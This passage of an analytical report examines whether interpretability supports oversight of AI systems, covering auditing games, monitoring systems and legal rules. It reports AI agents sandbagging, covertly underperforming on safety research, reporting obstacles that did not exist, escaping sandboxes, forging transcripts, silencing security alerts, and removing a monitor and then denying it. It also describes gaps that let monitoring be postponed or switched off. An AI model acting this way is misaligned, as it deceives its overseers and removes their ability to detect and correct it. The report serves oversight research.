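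Predicting a model's outputs is not enough for premise 2 because an overseer may predict an output without realizing that it is wrong. In Lipton's pneumonia example, a doctor could have learned to expect low risk scores for patients with asthma without seeing why those scores were dangerous.

A true account of the computation can leave the same gap. Suppose a researcher proves that the prime-number agent copied 29 and 97 from the test file. That is cheating if the developer wanted a working function, but it is right if she asked for a temporary stand-in so that colleagues could start testing the rest of the program. Examining the model alone can't settle whether it cheated, because that depends on what the developer asked for.

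If "interpretability" means monitorability, premise 2 is almost true by definition. It can still fail, because a monitor that is right 60% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time, gives an overseer little information about any one case. The argument then depends mainly on premise 1, so a developer has to show that this overseer, with the evidence she will actually have, can detect this kind of wrongdoing accurately enough to act on it.

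The first two premises are therefore easiest to believe if "interpretable" means something different in each. Nearly every language model is interpretable if the word means that it can explain its answers, and an overseer can nearly always catch an interpretable system if the word means highly monitorable. Someone who hears the argument quickly may take each premise in the sense that makes it true.

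### Amodei's case for looking inside

Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a prominent version of the argument in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He defines interpretability as "understanding the inner workings of AI systems". He describes research into features and the circuits that connect them, so in this report's terms he means decomposability and mechanistic faithfulness. He expects this understanding to bring several other things.

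One is prediction. He argues that we can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour, and so struggle to rule it out, because we don't understand the models' internal mechanisms. If he is right, understanding is necessary for prediction, but it may not be enough. Sometimes it is enough. After seeing how their model measured nesting, Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would make it close brackets wrongly, though the model was tiny and the task was simple.

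Another premise is that interpretability can detect deception. Amodei writes that there was no solid real-world evidence of AI deception because nobody could "catch the models red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts. He doubts that talking to a model can replace looking inside it, and compares this to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. This is a claim about monitorability that uses activations as the evidence.

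He also hopes that looking inside a model might make it possible to block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help, and to establish what dangerous knowledge the model has. Both would take a nearly complete decomposition of the model. He reports that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, while even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If an overseer searched such an incomplete list and found no dangerous concept, the result would barely lower their estimate of the probability that the model contains one.

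Finally, Amodei mentions mortgage decisions, which the law requires lenders to explain. An applicant needs a reason she can understand and dispute, and a diagram of circuits would not give her one. A lender could provide one by using a transparent decision tree, which requires none of the research he describes.

The essay uses "interpretability" in more than one sense, but Amodei mostly does not equivocate. He defines the word at the start and presents the benefits as hopes, with frequent use of "could" and "might". Halfway through, he imagines that researchers know every concept and circuit in a model and asks "So what?" He concedes that there is still a gap between theory and practical value.

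He describes an exercise to show that the gap can close. One team planted a flaw in a model, and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, and some of them made productive use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging evidence for premise 2, but it doesn't show how the successful teams would have done without the tools.

Amodei also keeps premise 3 separate. His long-run aim is a kind of brain scan for models. He compares it to an MRI, which a doctor uses to diagnose a disease and, after prescribing a treatment, to check whether it worked. He would bet strongly on such a scan becoming reliable within 5 to 10 years. He opposed making it a legal requirement for the time being, partly because it was not clear what companies should be required to do.

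His slogans are easier to misread than his argument. Anthropic's goal for 2027 is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Here "interpretability" means a set of research methods. A company can have excellent methods and a model that remains largely opaque to them, just as a hospital can have a good scanner that misses some patients' illnesses. A reader who concludes from progress in the field that Claude is now interpretable is the one who has switched the word's meaning, from the methods to a property of the model.

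### Scrutability and accountability

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) makes a related argument about government. Agencies have long needed experts to regulate complicated things, but courts, legislators and the public can't easily check what those experts do. Caputo calls the missing quality scrutability, meaning how readily the people who oversee or contest an official action can understand it. Outsiders should be able to understand the reasons for a decision and identify who is responsible for it.

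Caputo states that scrutability is a precondition for accountability, not accountability itself, so he doesn't claim that an overseer who understands a decision can correct it. He doesn't equivocate on "interpretability" either, and it has a small role in his argument. He lists it with technical alignment and scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check) as research that may eventually let courts verify the substance of an agency's reasoning, which he presents as the more speculative part of his proposal.

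His three concrete proposals hardly depend on any of the five properties, because agencies and courts could carry them out with a model whose internal workings nobody understands. An agency would keep a dossier on each AI system it uses, recording the system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. It would go through a new legal process whenever a change to the model effectively changed the rule the model applies. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI tools against set standards.

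Caputo hopes that AI will translate technical material into terms that judges and citizens can follow. A translation of an agency's reasoning can be easy to follow but wrong, just as an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Caputo also wants overseers to use AI to test the agency's evidence and assumptions, which would help protect them from this error. His own history shows that more disclosure doesn't guarantee more understanding. When the US government revised one number in its standard for fine particles in the air, the process took three years and drew 700,000 comments, and the statement that the law requires to be "concise" ran to 200 pages.

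*Suspicious Minds: Unmonitorable AI Undermines Accountability* (Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, is about whether AI can be monitored. It begins with incidents from that year in which AI agents broke into other organizations' computers and, in one case, sent a false tip to a real police department. The subtitle claims that accountability suffers when nobody can monitor a system. This claim is weaker than premises 2 and 3 together, because someone could accept it and still deny that monitoring is enough for accountability.

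O'Keefe and Winter add that progress in AI must not come at the expense of "AI scrutability". Caputo's scrutability is a property of government action, and either can exist without the other. An agency might publish clear reasons for a decision and name the responsible official while relying on a model that no monitor can follow. It might also use a well-monitored model and hide who made the decision. A lawyer who cited both texts for the importance of scrutability would have to specify what should be scrutable.

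The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, comes closer to equivocating. It opens with the black-box problem, which it describes as our inability to understand the internal reasoning that produces a model's output. It then says that reasoning models "change this picture" because they write out their reasoning step by step. This gives us more text to read, but we can't read the model's activations any better than before. The brief immediately warns that a chain of thought is not guaranteed to be a perfect guide, but readers who forget this warning will think the black-box problem has been solved.

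### From detecting to correcting

An overseer who knows that a system is misbehaving may still be unable to stop it, in which case premise 2 holds but premise 3 fails. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that an effective overseer needs causal power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. Of these, interpretability in any of its senses can supply only the information.

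Premise 2 is also only about what the overseer can tell, so it can be true even when no one is looking. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have noticed the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitor was not running. OpenAI is judging its own monitor in hindsight, so the finding deserves some caution. If it is right, the agents were monitorable, but OpenAI was not monitoring them.

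The investigation afterwards relied on text too. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and the messages the agents had exchanged. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. The investigators still learned that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, a kind of finding that Amodei had expected to require looking inside the model. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small successful forgeries, and METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

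Henry supports monitoring what agents write, but he insists that this is not the same as reading what they compute. The Frontier Model Forum's brief conflates the two. Henry concludes that the model "looked unreadable because it went unread". This seems to overestimate the available tools. Henry himself quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. If nobody had a tool that could read the model's computation in such an episode, then it was unreadable in practice.

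In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue that understanding a system doesn't by itself entitle anyone to use it. They accept that evidence about a model's mechanisms can make deployment safer, which they call the open-box principle. The fallacy is to treat such evidence as the decisive condition for deployment. A fully understood system may still be unfit for use if nobody monitors it after release, nobody is responsible for it, the people it affects can't appeal, or nobody has the authority to withdraw it. They want whoever deploys a system to state in advance which events will lead to its restriction or withdrawal, who decides, and how long the decision takes.

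They also cite a review of documents for AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Only 9.0% of these documents contained a prospective study of how the device performs after it reaches the market. An overseer relying on the other documents would lack this evidence, however well they could have understood it.

Another of their citations bears more directly on premise 3. In a clinical experiment, Basu and colleagues could detect information about hazards in a model's activations better than the model's outputs reflected it, with a gap of 53 percentage points. Konrad and colleagues take this as a sign that understanding may not translate into action. The result does count against the belief that a model will act on whatever its activations contain, but an overseer with a good detector doesn't have to repair the model. She could send the cases it flags to a doctor,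 and the gap would then be a reason to monitor the activations.

People who have the power to intervene may also gradually stop considering whether they should. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that AI tools that give direct answers, instead of supporting deliberation, were associated with growing reliance over time. When such a tool later gave wrong guidance, that reliance made people worse at noticing even obvious errors. He warns policymakers against confusing human presence with human judgement.

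### Several imperfect kinds of evidence

The most practical reply is that no overseer has to rely on one property. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used to believe that studying the inside of models was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now recommends combining imperfect methods, including behavioural tests, chain-of-thought monitoring and examining activations. Orgad and colleagues cite him and his colleagues for a "pragmatic" approach that tries to solve specific problems with models as well as reverse-engineering them.

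A simple calculation supports him, within limits. Suppose one monitor reads an agent's reasoning and misses 30% of its harmful actions, while another reads its activations and misses 40%. If they miss cases independently and the overseer investigates whenever either one raises an alert, only 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of harmful actions go undetected. If the second monitor misses every case that the first one misses, 30% still do. A second kind of evidence therefore helps to the extent that it reveals harmful actions the first one misses, but the overseer also has to deal with false alarms from both monitors.

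Nanda doubts that behavioural tests or methods for looking inside a model will, without a breakthrough, reliably detect deception in systems far more capable than people. Researchers often argue that a deceptive model could give whatever answers people want, but that faking its internal processes would be much harder. He thinks they apply a double standard, because they see the flaws in behavioural tests clearly but forget that methods for looking inside have deep flaws too, including the difficulty of proving that something is absent.

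A portfolio can therefore support oversight even though the original argument still fails. That argument relied on a single property that both makes the system interpretable and informs its overseer. A portfolio has several detectors, each with an error rate, so anyone defending it has to measure how they perform together.

### Usefulness before definitions

Another reply is that arguments about words distract from whether the research helps anyone. Orgad and colleagues propose to judge the research by the decisions it makes possible. They define an insight as actionable if it leads people to do something outside interpretability research that they would not otherwise have done. They cite Stephen Casper's complaint that weak evaluation holds back practical tools, and they want researchers to compare their methods with ordinary ones such as prompting, not only with one another. At a 2025 workshop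 on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable.

This is a sensible standard for research, and it would expose many bad arguments for premise 2. If a company claims that its tool helps overseers catch cheating, researchers can give the tool to some overseers and not to others and count the cases each group catches. But testing for usefulness still requires definitions, because to design that experiment researchers have to decide which overseer, which evidence and which behaviour they mean. Orgad and colleagues make such distinctions themselves, for example by treating understandability as independent of faithfulness.

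The purposes also vary, and better performance counts as a success along with better safety. A method that helps engineers choose training data may be highly actionable without giving an overseer any new way to notice that an agent is cheating.

Orgad and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody can fully establish alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what a model is optimizing for. Konrad and colleagues hold that mechanistic transparency is unnecessary where people can check the outputs independently. These positions conflict less than they seem to, since a bank can check a particular calculation without knowing what its model is optimizing for, but a series of correct calculations would not prove that the model has no harmful aim. If Orgad and colleagues are right, studying a model's internals is necessary for fully establishing alignment, but premise 2 requires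 it to be sufficient.

### Do the skeptics ask too much?

Potts, who has defended interpretability research against its skeptics, could fairly object that critics demand more of it than of other young fields. Orgad and colleagues argue that dismissing the attempt to understand language models would be premature, because the models have existed in their current form for only about five years.

Konrad and colleagues give a different reason for requiring less understanding of AI systems. Societies have long governed human experts without knowing how their brains work. A surgeon, for example, has to pass examinations and work under supervision, the hospital monitors her results, patients can sue, and a board can take away her licence. Requiring a mechanistic understanding of every AI system before use would hold AI to an unusual standard.

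The comparison has a weakness that Konrad and colleagues partly acknowledge. Examinations work for surgeons because examiners can assume that a candidate who operates well under observation will usually operate well the next day. That assumption may not hold for models. Researchers have shown that models can be good at telling tests from ordinary use, and that developers can prompt or train them to do badly on chosen tests. In one experiment that Konrad and colleagues cite, Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished records of tests from records of ordinary use with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Konrad and colleagues propose using several independent evaluators and continuing to monitor models after release. Evidence from inside the model would also be useful, because it might reveal that a model is behaving well only for the test.

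Oversight can begin long before anyone fully understands a model, as the objection says. But that point only counts against people who require full understanding. The argument at issue wrongly assumes that a little understanding, in an unspecified sense, guarantees oversight. Even in a young field, it is reasonable to ask the argument's defenders to specify the sense they mean and test the premise.

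### One formal definition

If the word causes the trouble, one remedy is to define it so precisely that nobody can shift between senses. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, complain that existing definitions don't tell anyone how to test for interpretability or design for it. They propose four conditions, which they call symmetries, and hypothesize that a model is interpretable to a given person if it satisfies all of them:

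- Inference equivariance: the person can correctly predict the model's outputs.
- Information invariance: the model keeps only the information in the input that it needs for the task.
- Concept-closure invariance: the model's variables mean what the corresponding human concepts mean.
- Structural invariance: the model has a form that the person can reason about. For someone who can follow only weighted sums, it has to be a weighted sum.

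Suppose a loan model takes an applicant's debt-to-income ratio and returns 0 or 1. One can either translate the ratio into the applicant's terms ("heavily in debt") and let the applicant predict the decision, or run the model and translate its output ("refused"). The first condition holds if both methods give the same result for every input.

A person usually can't check every possible input. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues wrongly describe this as more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but checking them all at a billion per second would still take about 40 trillion years. They add the second condition for this reason. If a model first reduces the image to a few relevant facts and decides from those alone, a person has to check only the combinations of those facts.

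The proposal has several advantages. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that being able to predict a model is essential but not enough for interpretability, so their definition doesn't equate interpretability with simulatability. They argue that methods such as LIME and SHAP don't qualify, because these methods work on the original inputs and don't guarantee that a smaller set of relevant facts exists. Their definition is also relative to a person, so a model may be interpretable to a statistician but not to a patient.

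Under this definition, premise 2 becomes much more credible. Someone who can predict every output, in concepts she shares with the model, will recognize most wrong outputs if she knows what the right ones are. But premise 1 becomes false for every large language model in use, since nobody can predict all of a model's outputs or reason about its structure as a whole. The argument therefore no longer applies to the systems that people most want to oversee.

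The definition would also exclude a case in which oversight works. The prime-number agent fails all four conditions for any human overseer, yet a programmer who reads its three-line function can see the cheat immediately. Monitorability doesn't fit the definition because the evidence that reveals a cheat may lie entirely outside the model. A regulator who used the definition as the test for oversight would reject systems that people can monitor well enough for a limited purpose.

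### Doing without the word

The opposite remedy is to stop using the term "interpretability". In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that the term lacks a precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that they often want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. She recommends discussing those ends directly, since there may be other ways to reach them. For example, an employer worried about discrimination could compare how its software treats matched applications from men and women without interpreting the software.

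This is good advice for oversight, and following it does not weaken the argument. "An overseer who reads this agent's code can detect hard-coded answers" is a better first premise than "this agent is interpretable", because someone could check whether it is true. Konrad and colleagues do much the same when they replace the question of whether a model is transparent with questions about who checks it and who can withdraw it.

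Banning the word "interpretability" would not end the confusion. OpenAI uses "monitorability" in both a broad and a narrow sense in the same document, researchers measure "faithfulness" in incompatible ways, and people already apply "scrutability" to both governments and models. The meaning of any replacement would probably drift in the same way once people used it in headlines.

The noun "interpretability" also has a harmless use, as the name of a research field. Amodei, Caputo, and Orgad and colleagues all use it this way. A field's name can be loose, as "medicine" is, without misleading anyone about a particular case. Most of the confusion comes from the adjective, because "this model is interpretable" sounds like a test result. A developer who kept the noun but stopped using the adjective would have to report the test itself.

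## Which property each oversight task requires

The test a developer should report depends on what the overseer has to do. Three of the five oversight tasks should each be split in two because their parts have different requirements. Showing that a model has no hidden aim requires more than finding a hidden aim, and explaining an agent's actions requires more than establishing what they were. The official who reviews a decision and the person who contests it also need different things.

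| Task | Property needed | Helpful but not needed | Evidence that would show it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a hidden aim before deployment | Monitorability: auditors can tell models with the aim from models without it | Decomposability, post-hoc explanation | Auditors who don't know the answers find planted aims and clear innocent models | Experiments |
| Certifying that there is no hidden aim | Monitorability with very few misses, or nearly complete decomposability with mechanistic faithfulness | Simulatability | Long runs of success with many kinds of planted aim | Reasoning |
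| Monitoring during use | Monitorability | Decomposability, mechanistic faithfulness | Rates of detection and false alarms on real activity | Experiments and practice |
| Finding out what an agent did | None of the five, if independent records exist | Readable chain of thought | Logs that the agent could not alter | Practice |
| Finding out why it did it | Mechanistic faithfulness | Post-hoc explanation, as a source of hypotheses | Changing the supposed cause changes the behaviour | Reasoning |
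| Reviewing one decision | Monitorability: the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones | Post-hoc explanation that makes the output easier to check | Reviewers overrule more wrong outputs but no more right ones | Experiments |
| Contesting one decision | Post-hoc explanation that is faithful about the main factors | Simulatability | Changing a stated factor changes the decision | Reasoning |
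| Judging open-ended work | None of the five, if someone can check the product; otherwise monitorability of the model's effort | Readable chain of thought | Reviewers find planted errors | Some of each |

"Experiments" and "practice" mean that someone has tried the task and reported the result, often for only a few models. "Reasoning" means that the entry follows from what the task involves and nobody has tested it directly.

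### Finding a hidden aim

In an auditing game, one team hides something in a model and another team tries to find it. In a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, teams searched for an objective that the researchers had planted. Such games test whether auditors can find something hidden. To test for false alarms as well, researchers have to give auditors models that look suspicious but have nothing hidden in them.

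Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, did this in a game led by the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means concealing an ability, for example by deliberately failing a test for dangerous skills. A red team prepared five language models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers prove that the ability was there. A blue team then spent 160 person-hours looking for the sandbaggers, using the models' answers, special prompts and probes. In a second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

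| Model | What the red team had made | Blue team's confidence that it was sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | A sandbagger that imitated a much smaller model on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | A sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | An innocent model that overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | An innocent model that sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
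| Yew | A small innocent model padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team's judgment counted as right if it assigned a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to a model that was sandbagging, or at most 50% to one that wasn't. It was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second, so random guessing with a coin would probably have done better. The scoring rules may have led the team to exaggerate its confidence. After the first phase, it declared Cedar the only model fit for deployment.

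Cedar was hard to catch because its mistakes were ordinary. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones, it answered 8 instead of 11, as a weak model might. But the innocent models' quirks looked like signs of guilt to the blue team and its automated readers.

The probes did better. The blue team had trained them to distinguish honest from dishonest statements, and they scored clearly higher on Cedar across many tests. But they also reacted to double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to act on their results. Taylor and colleagues concluded afterwards that examining which words the probes reacted to would have given the team more confidence in some of them. That understanding would have helped, although the probes detected Cedar without it.

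The blue team's most effective method was to train a model on one correct answer from a stronger model and check whether its scores jumped, which involved no explanation of the model's behavior. Cedar's scores jumped. The training would have raised Oak's score on the hacking tasks by 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time before trying that and did not get to Yew. Even this method cannot prove that a model was deliberately underperforming, because Baobab, which was not, also gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions.

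The same training restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. A developer could therefore train every model this way before testing its abilities, which Taylor and colleagues recommend for the short term. This would correct sandbagging without detecting which models were doing it, which is unusual for an oversight task. The training may not work on other kinds of sandbagging, because the red team gave its models a habit of underperforming, not a goal that underperforming would serve. A model with such a goal might resist the training, or might reveal that it is sandbagging by reasoning about its plan.

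### Certifying that there is no hidden aim

One discovery is enough to show that a model has a problem. As with the search for a model's parts, finding nothing is good evidence only if the searchers have a record of finding what is there. The sandbagging game can't establish that record. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate a detection rate from a single blue team and ten models, five of which came from an easier trial game.

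Suppose auditors want to show that they miss fewer than 5% of planted aims. Finding 59 in a row would be reasonable evidence, because auditors who missed exactly 5% would do that only about 4.8% of the time, compared with about 5.1% for 58 in a row. Together, the trial game and the final game contained four sandbaggers. Even 59 successes would be evidence only about the kinds of aim that red teams think of planting.

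Training a model not to scheme makes certification harder. Apollo Research points out that such training may eliminate the scheming or teach the model to hide it better, and that the bad behaviour disappears in both cases. An auditor then has to know why the behaviour changed, which a faithful account of the model's computation would show. Without such an account, she has to rely on testing the model in unfamiliar situations, preferably ones it does not recognize as tests.

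OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts that nobody can test a model in every possible environment, so developers have to use proxies. These proxies can mislead in unexpected directions. OpenAI found that models that often thought about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect such models to behave better in tests. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models, but its score was not an estimate of how often a model would misbehave.

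Real use also produces failures that nobody has built a test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's existing tests had not captured these failures, so it paused access and built new tests. Sheahan's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026) proposes finding such failures from the way users respond to a model. This is a sensible way to catch what auditors missed, but it works only after the failure has reached a user.

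A certificate that a model has no hidden aim could instead rest on an almost complete list of the model's parts and a faithful account of how they combine. Nobody has either for a large model, so no property anyone can currently demonstrate supports certifying one.

### Monitoring during use

OpenAI described an expanded monitoring system on 29 October 2026. It spends little computing power on most activity and more on whatever looks suspicious. According to NDTV Profit, it has four layers:

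- Layer 0: probes scan the model's activations. OpenAI has tuned them to miss as little as possible, at the cost of false alarms.
- Layer 1: a language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and looks for deception, unauthorized actions and attempts to manipulate tests.
- Layer 2: an investigating agent reconstructs the events behind an alert. It can read the available transcripts and run code in an isolated environment.
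- Layer 3: for sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records, and decides whether to alert a person.

A probe can be useful even if nobody understands how a model misbehaves, as long as the probe's score rises when the model does something wrong. For example, the probes flagged Cedar while the blue team had no idea what the red team had done.

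But nobody can tell in advance what such a probe will miss. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language article about the same announcement, reports that the company is still assessing whether its probes detect unknown kinds of misbehaviour. The company therefore also passes a random 5% of the activity the probes clear to layer 1. If the probes always miss some new trick, and each instance has an independent 5% chance of review, it takes 14 instances for layer 1 to have a better than even chance of seeing at least one, and 59 for a 95% chance. The sample is therefore a good way to discover repeated misbehaviour, but it is unlikely to stop a single disastrous act.

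The system has had one reported success in live training. In September, a model found a way to reach the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This is evidence for monitoring, but probably not for the probes, because NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's most advanced training runs skip layer 0 and go straight to layer 1 since the probes are so sensitive. In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, the expanded system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' first escape.

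Diario TI summarizes a three-week test in which two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, looked for ways around an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring, which was in place until 21 July. Between May and July, about 10% of the activity that OpenAI meant to monitor from Codex, its coding agent, may have gone unreviewed. The monitor also ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could postpone review indefinitely by continuing to work. Anyone who controlled the software that connected to the system could also switch off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI says it has fixed most of these flaws.

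These flaws are unrelated to how monitorable the models are, because no monitor can flag a transcript it never receives. False alarms can also leave bad actions unattended. Only alerts from the most advanced training runs can wake someone at night. Other alerts are left until working hours, and alerts to staff are switched off for internal use of Codex.

The table's entry for monitoring therefore has good but limited support. Monitors that detect without understanding have caught real misbehaviour, but the share they catch is unknown because OpenAI did not publish detection rates. OpenAI also counts security measures among its three main safeguards. These limit what a model can reach, and they require none of the five properties.

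### Investigating incidents

Two incidents in October 2026 show the difference between establishing what an agent did and explaining it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, an agent working on an internal task suppressed automatic security alerts after deciding that an earlier instruction not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, also covered safety notifications. Three days later, another agent removed a safety monitor while copying code and then wrongly denied it. OpenAI established these events but says it does not "yet have a satisfying explanation".

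At least two explanations fit. The agents may have misread routine instructions, or they may tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so. Their written reasoning cannot show which explanation is correct, because an agent looking for an excuse could write the same sentence as one that made an honest mistake.

The difference doesn't matter for detection, because a monitor can flag a telltale sentence regardless of what produced it. But it does matter for preventing a repeat. Clearer instructions would fix a misreading, but an agent that dislikes monitoring would just find a different excuse. To choose the remedy, an investigator has to know what the agent would have done if the instruction had been different, and she can learn that only from an account that matches the computation.

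She may be able to get a rough account of the cause by experimenting on the inputs, without examining the activations. She could give the agent the same instruction in two versions of the task, one with safety alerts and one with equally frequent messages about something harmless, such as finished backups. If the agent silenced the safety alerts far more often, misreading could not be the whole explanation. To answer a finer question, such as whether the model represents monitoring as a threat, she would need to intervene on the activations.

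OpenAI says that it is testing whether its models have such a tendency. No published investigation has compared remedies chosen with and without a faithful account, so this row of the table is based on reasoning. Many investigations also do not need to establish why the agent acted as it did. To contain an incident, responders mainly need to know which machines an agent reached, and network logs show that better than any account of its motives.

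### Reviewing and contesting single decisions

The European Union's AI Act (2024) covers both the reviewer and the person affected in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. The wording of three articles calls for different properties.

Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the organizations that deploy it to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". These organizations must be able to interpret the output, not the model. If a credit system returns 0.7, a bank has to know whether this is the probability of repayment or of default, how accurate it is, and for which applicants it is less reliable. A good manual can provide this information even if nobody understands how the model works. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that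 helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". Article 13 therefore requires none of the five properties in full.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system in use be able to monitor its operation, including to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". This calls for monitorability with a human observer and some simulatability, because overseers can recognise unexpected performance only if they can roughly predict what the system will do. They must also be able to "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account, for example, the available interpretation tools. A merely plausible explanation is therefore not enough, but the reference to available tools does not oblige anyone to build one. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system, so the Article covers the power to intervene as well as the ability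 to detect problems.

Article 86 lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organization that made a decision about them with the help of certain high-risk systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The system's role depends on how the organization uses it, so a bank that doesn't know how its model computes a score can still truthfully say that its staff refuse everyone who scores below 0.4.

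Explaining the main elements of the decision is more demanding. If the score settled the decision, those elements presumably include whatever drove the score. Suppose the bank tells an applicant that her debts were too high, when the model had lowered her score because of her postcode. The explanation is clear, but she would waste her appeal disputing her debts. Article 86 does not explicitly require an explanation to be true of the model, and a court might read it loosely, but a false explanation seems unlikely to be meaningful to someone deciding what to contest. She needs an explanation that is faithful about the main factors, but it doesn't need to cover the rest of the computation.

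There is better experimental evidence about what the reviewer needs. In the experiments described earlier, explanations that made advice easier to check helped people reject wrong advice. Other explanations often made people accept more of the advice. A reviewer can also use evidence independent of the model, such as the applicant's bank statements.

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The date for Article 86 is less clear. It is in a different chapter, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, so its practical effect may depend on the postponed rules that define them.

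### Judging open-ended work

Someone judging a long report or program might look inside the model for signs that it did the job badly, or look for faults in the work itself. The second approach worked better in a recent case. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's account, in which its researchers noticed that Astra, when working on safety research, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. In most of the sessions where this happened, Astra's chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

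Checking the product did reveal that Astra was holding back. OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make models more capable, and scored the results against a list of requirements that Astra could not see. Astra met about 10% of the requirements on the tasks described as safety research and about 16% on the others. It took both scores to show that Astra was holding back, because a low score alone could mean that the task was difficult. The comparison did not show why, and Marcus Williams, whom the post also quotes, thinks Astra may simply have found the safety tasks dubious without wanting to refuse them.

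Most reviewers have no hidden list of requirements, but they can still divide the work into claims and check some of them. If a report makes 200 claims and 10 are false, a reviewer who checks 30 at random has an 81% chance of finding at least one false claim. If only one claim is false, her chance is 15%. Sampling is likely to expose careless work but to miss a single well-placed falsehood. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning could help by pointing to the claims where the model was unsure or took a shortcut, even if the reviewer then judges those claims on their own merits.

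As models improve, fewer people will be able to judge the product unaided. Li and colleagues note that once a monitor may be better than human experts, its agreement with them no longer shows that it is right. They suggest using other evidence, such as running an attack that a security report claims is possible. When nobody can check the work this way, as with a long-range policy forecast, an overseer has little to rely on except whether the model tried its best. She then needs monitorability of effort, which the sandbagging game and Astra's safety research both suggest is hard to achieve.

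### How mature the methods are

The UK AI Security Institute's *Loss of Oversight*, which Taylor wrote with four colleagues in May 2026, assesses how ready each source of evidence is. It draws on the research literature and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and non-profits.

| Source of evidence | State of the method in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Actions alone | A minimum that works where harmful actions are obvious |
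| Chain of thought | The most informative source for monitoring, but under significant pressure |
| Tests before deployment | In use, but models that recognize tests already threaten some results |
| Probes | Developers are starting to use them in products |
| More advanced analysis of activations | Auditors use it experimentally; not ready for most safety-critical uses |
| Training models to be honest or to monitor others | Mostly at an early stage |

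*Loss of Oversight* identifies more than twenty ways in which current methods could become less effective. For example, today's systems store memories and communicate in text that an overseer can read, but future systems may store memories as lists of numbers. The paper concludes that oversight is likely to deteriorate unless someone intervenes, and that newer methods are not mature enough to replace current ones. These conclusions are based on expert judgement rather than measurement, and the experts disagreed on important points, such as whether models will come to reason mainly in their activations. Astra's less revealing chain of thought, four months later, was the kind of change they had warned about.

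The more mature methods are mostly useful for tasks that require monitorability. Certifying that a model has no hidden aim, or explaining its actions in terms of its computation, requires advanced analysis of activations, which is still experimental.

### A licensing statement for the coding agent

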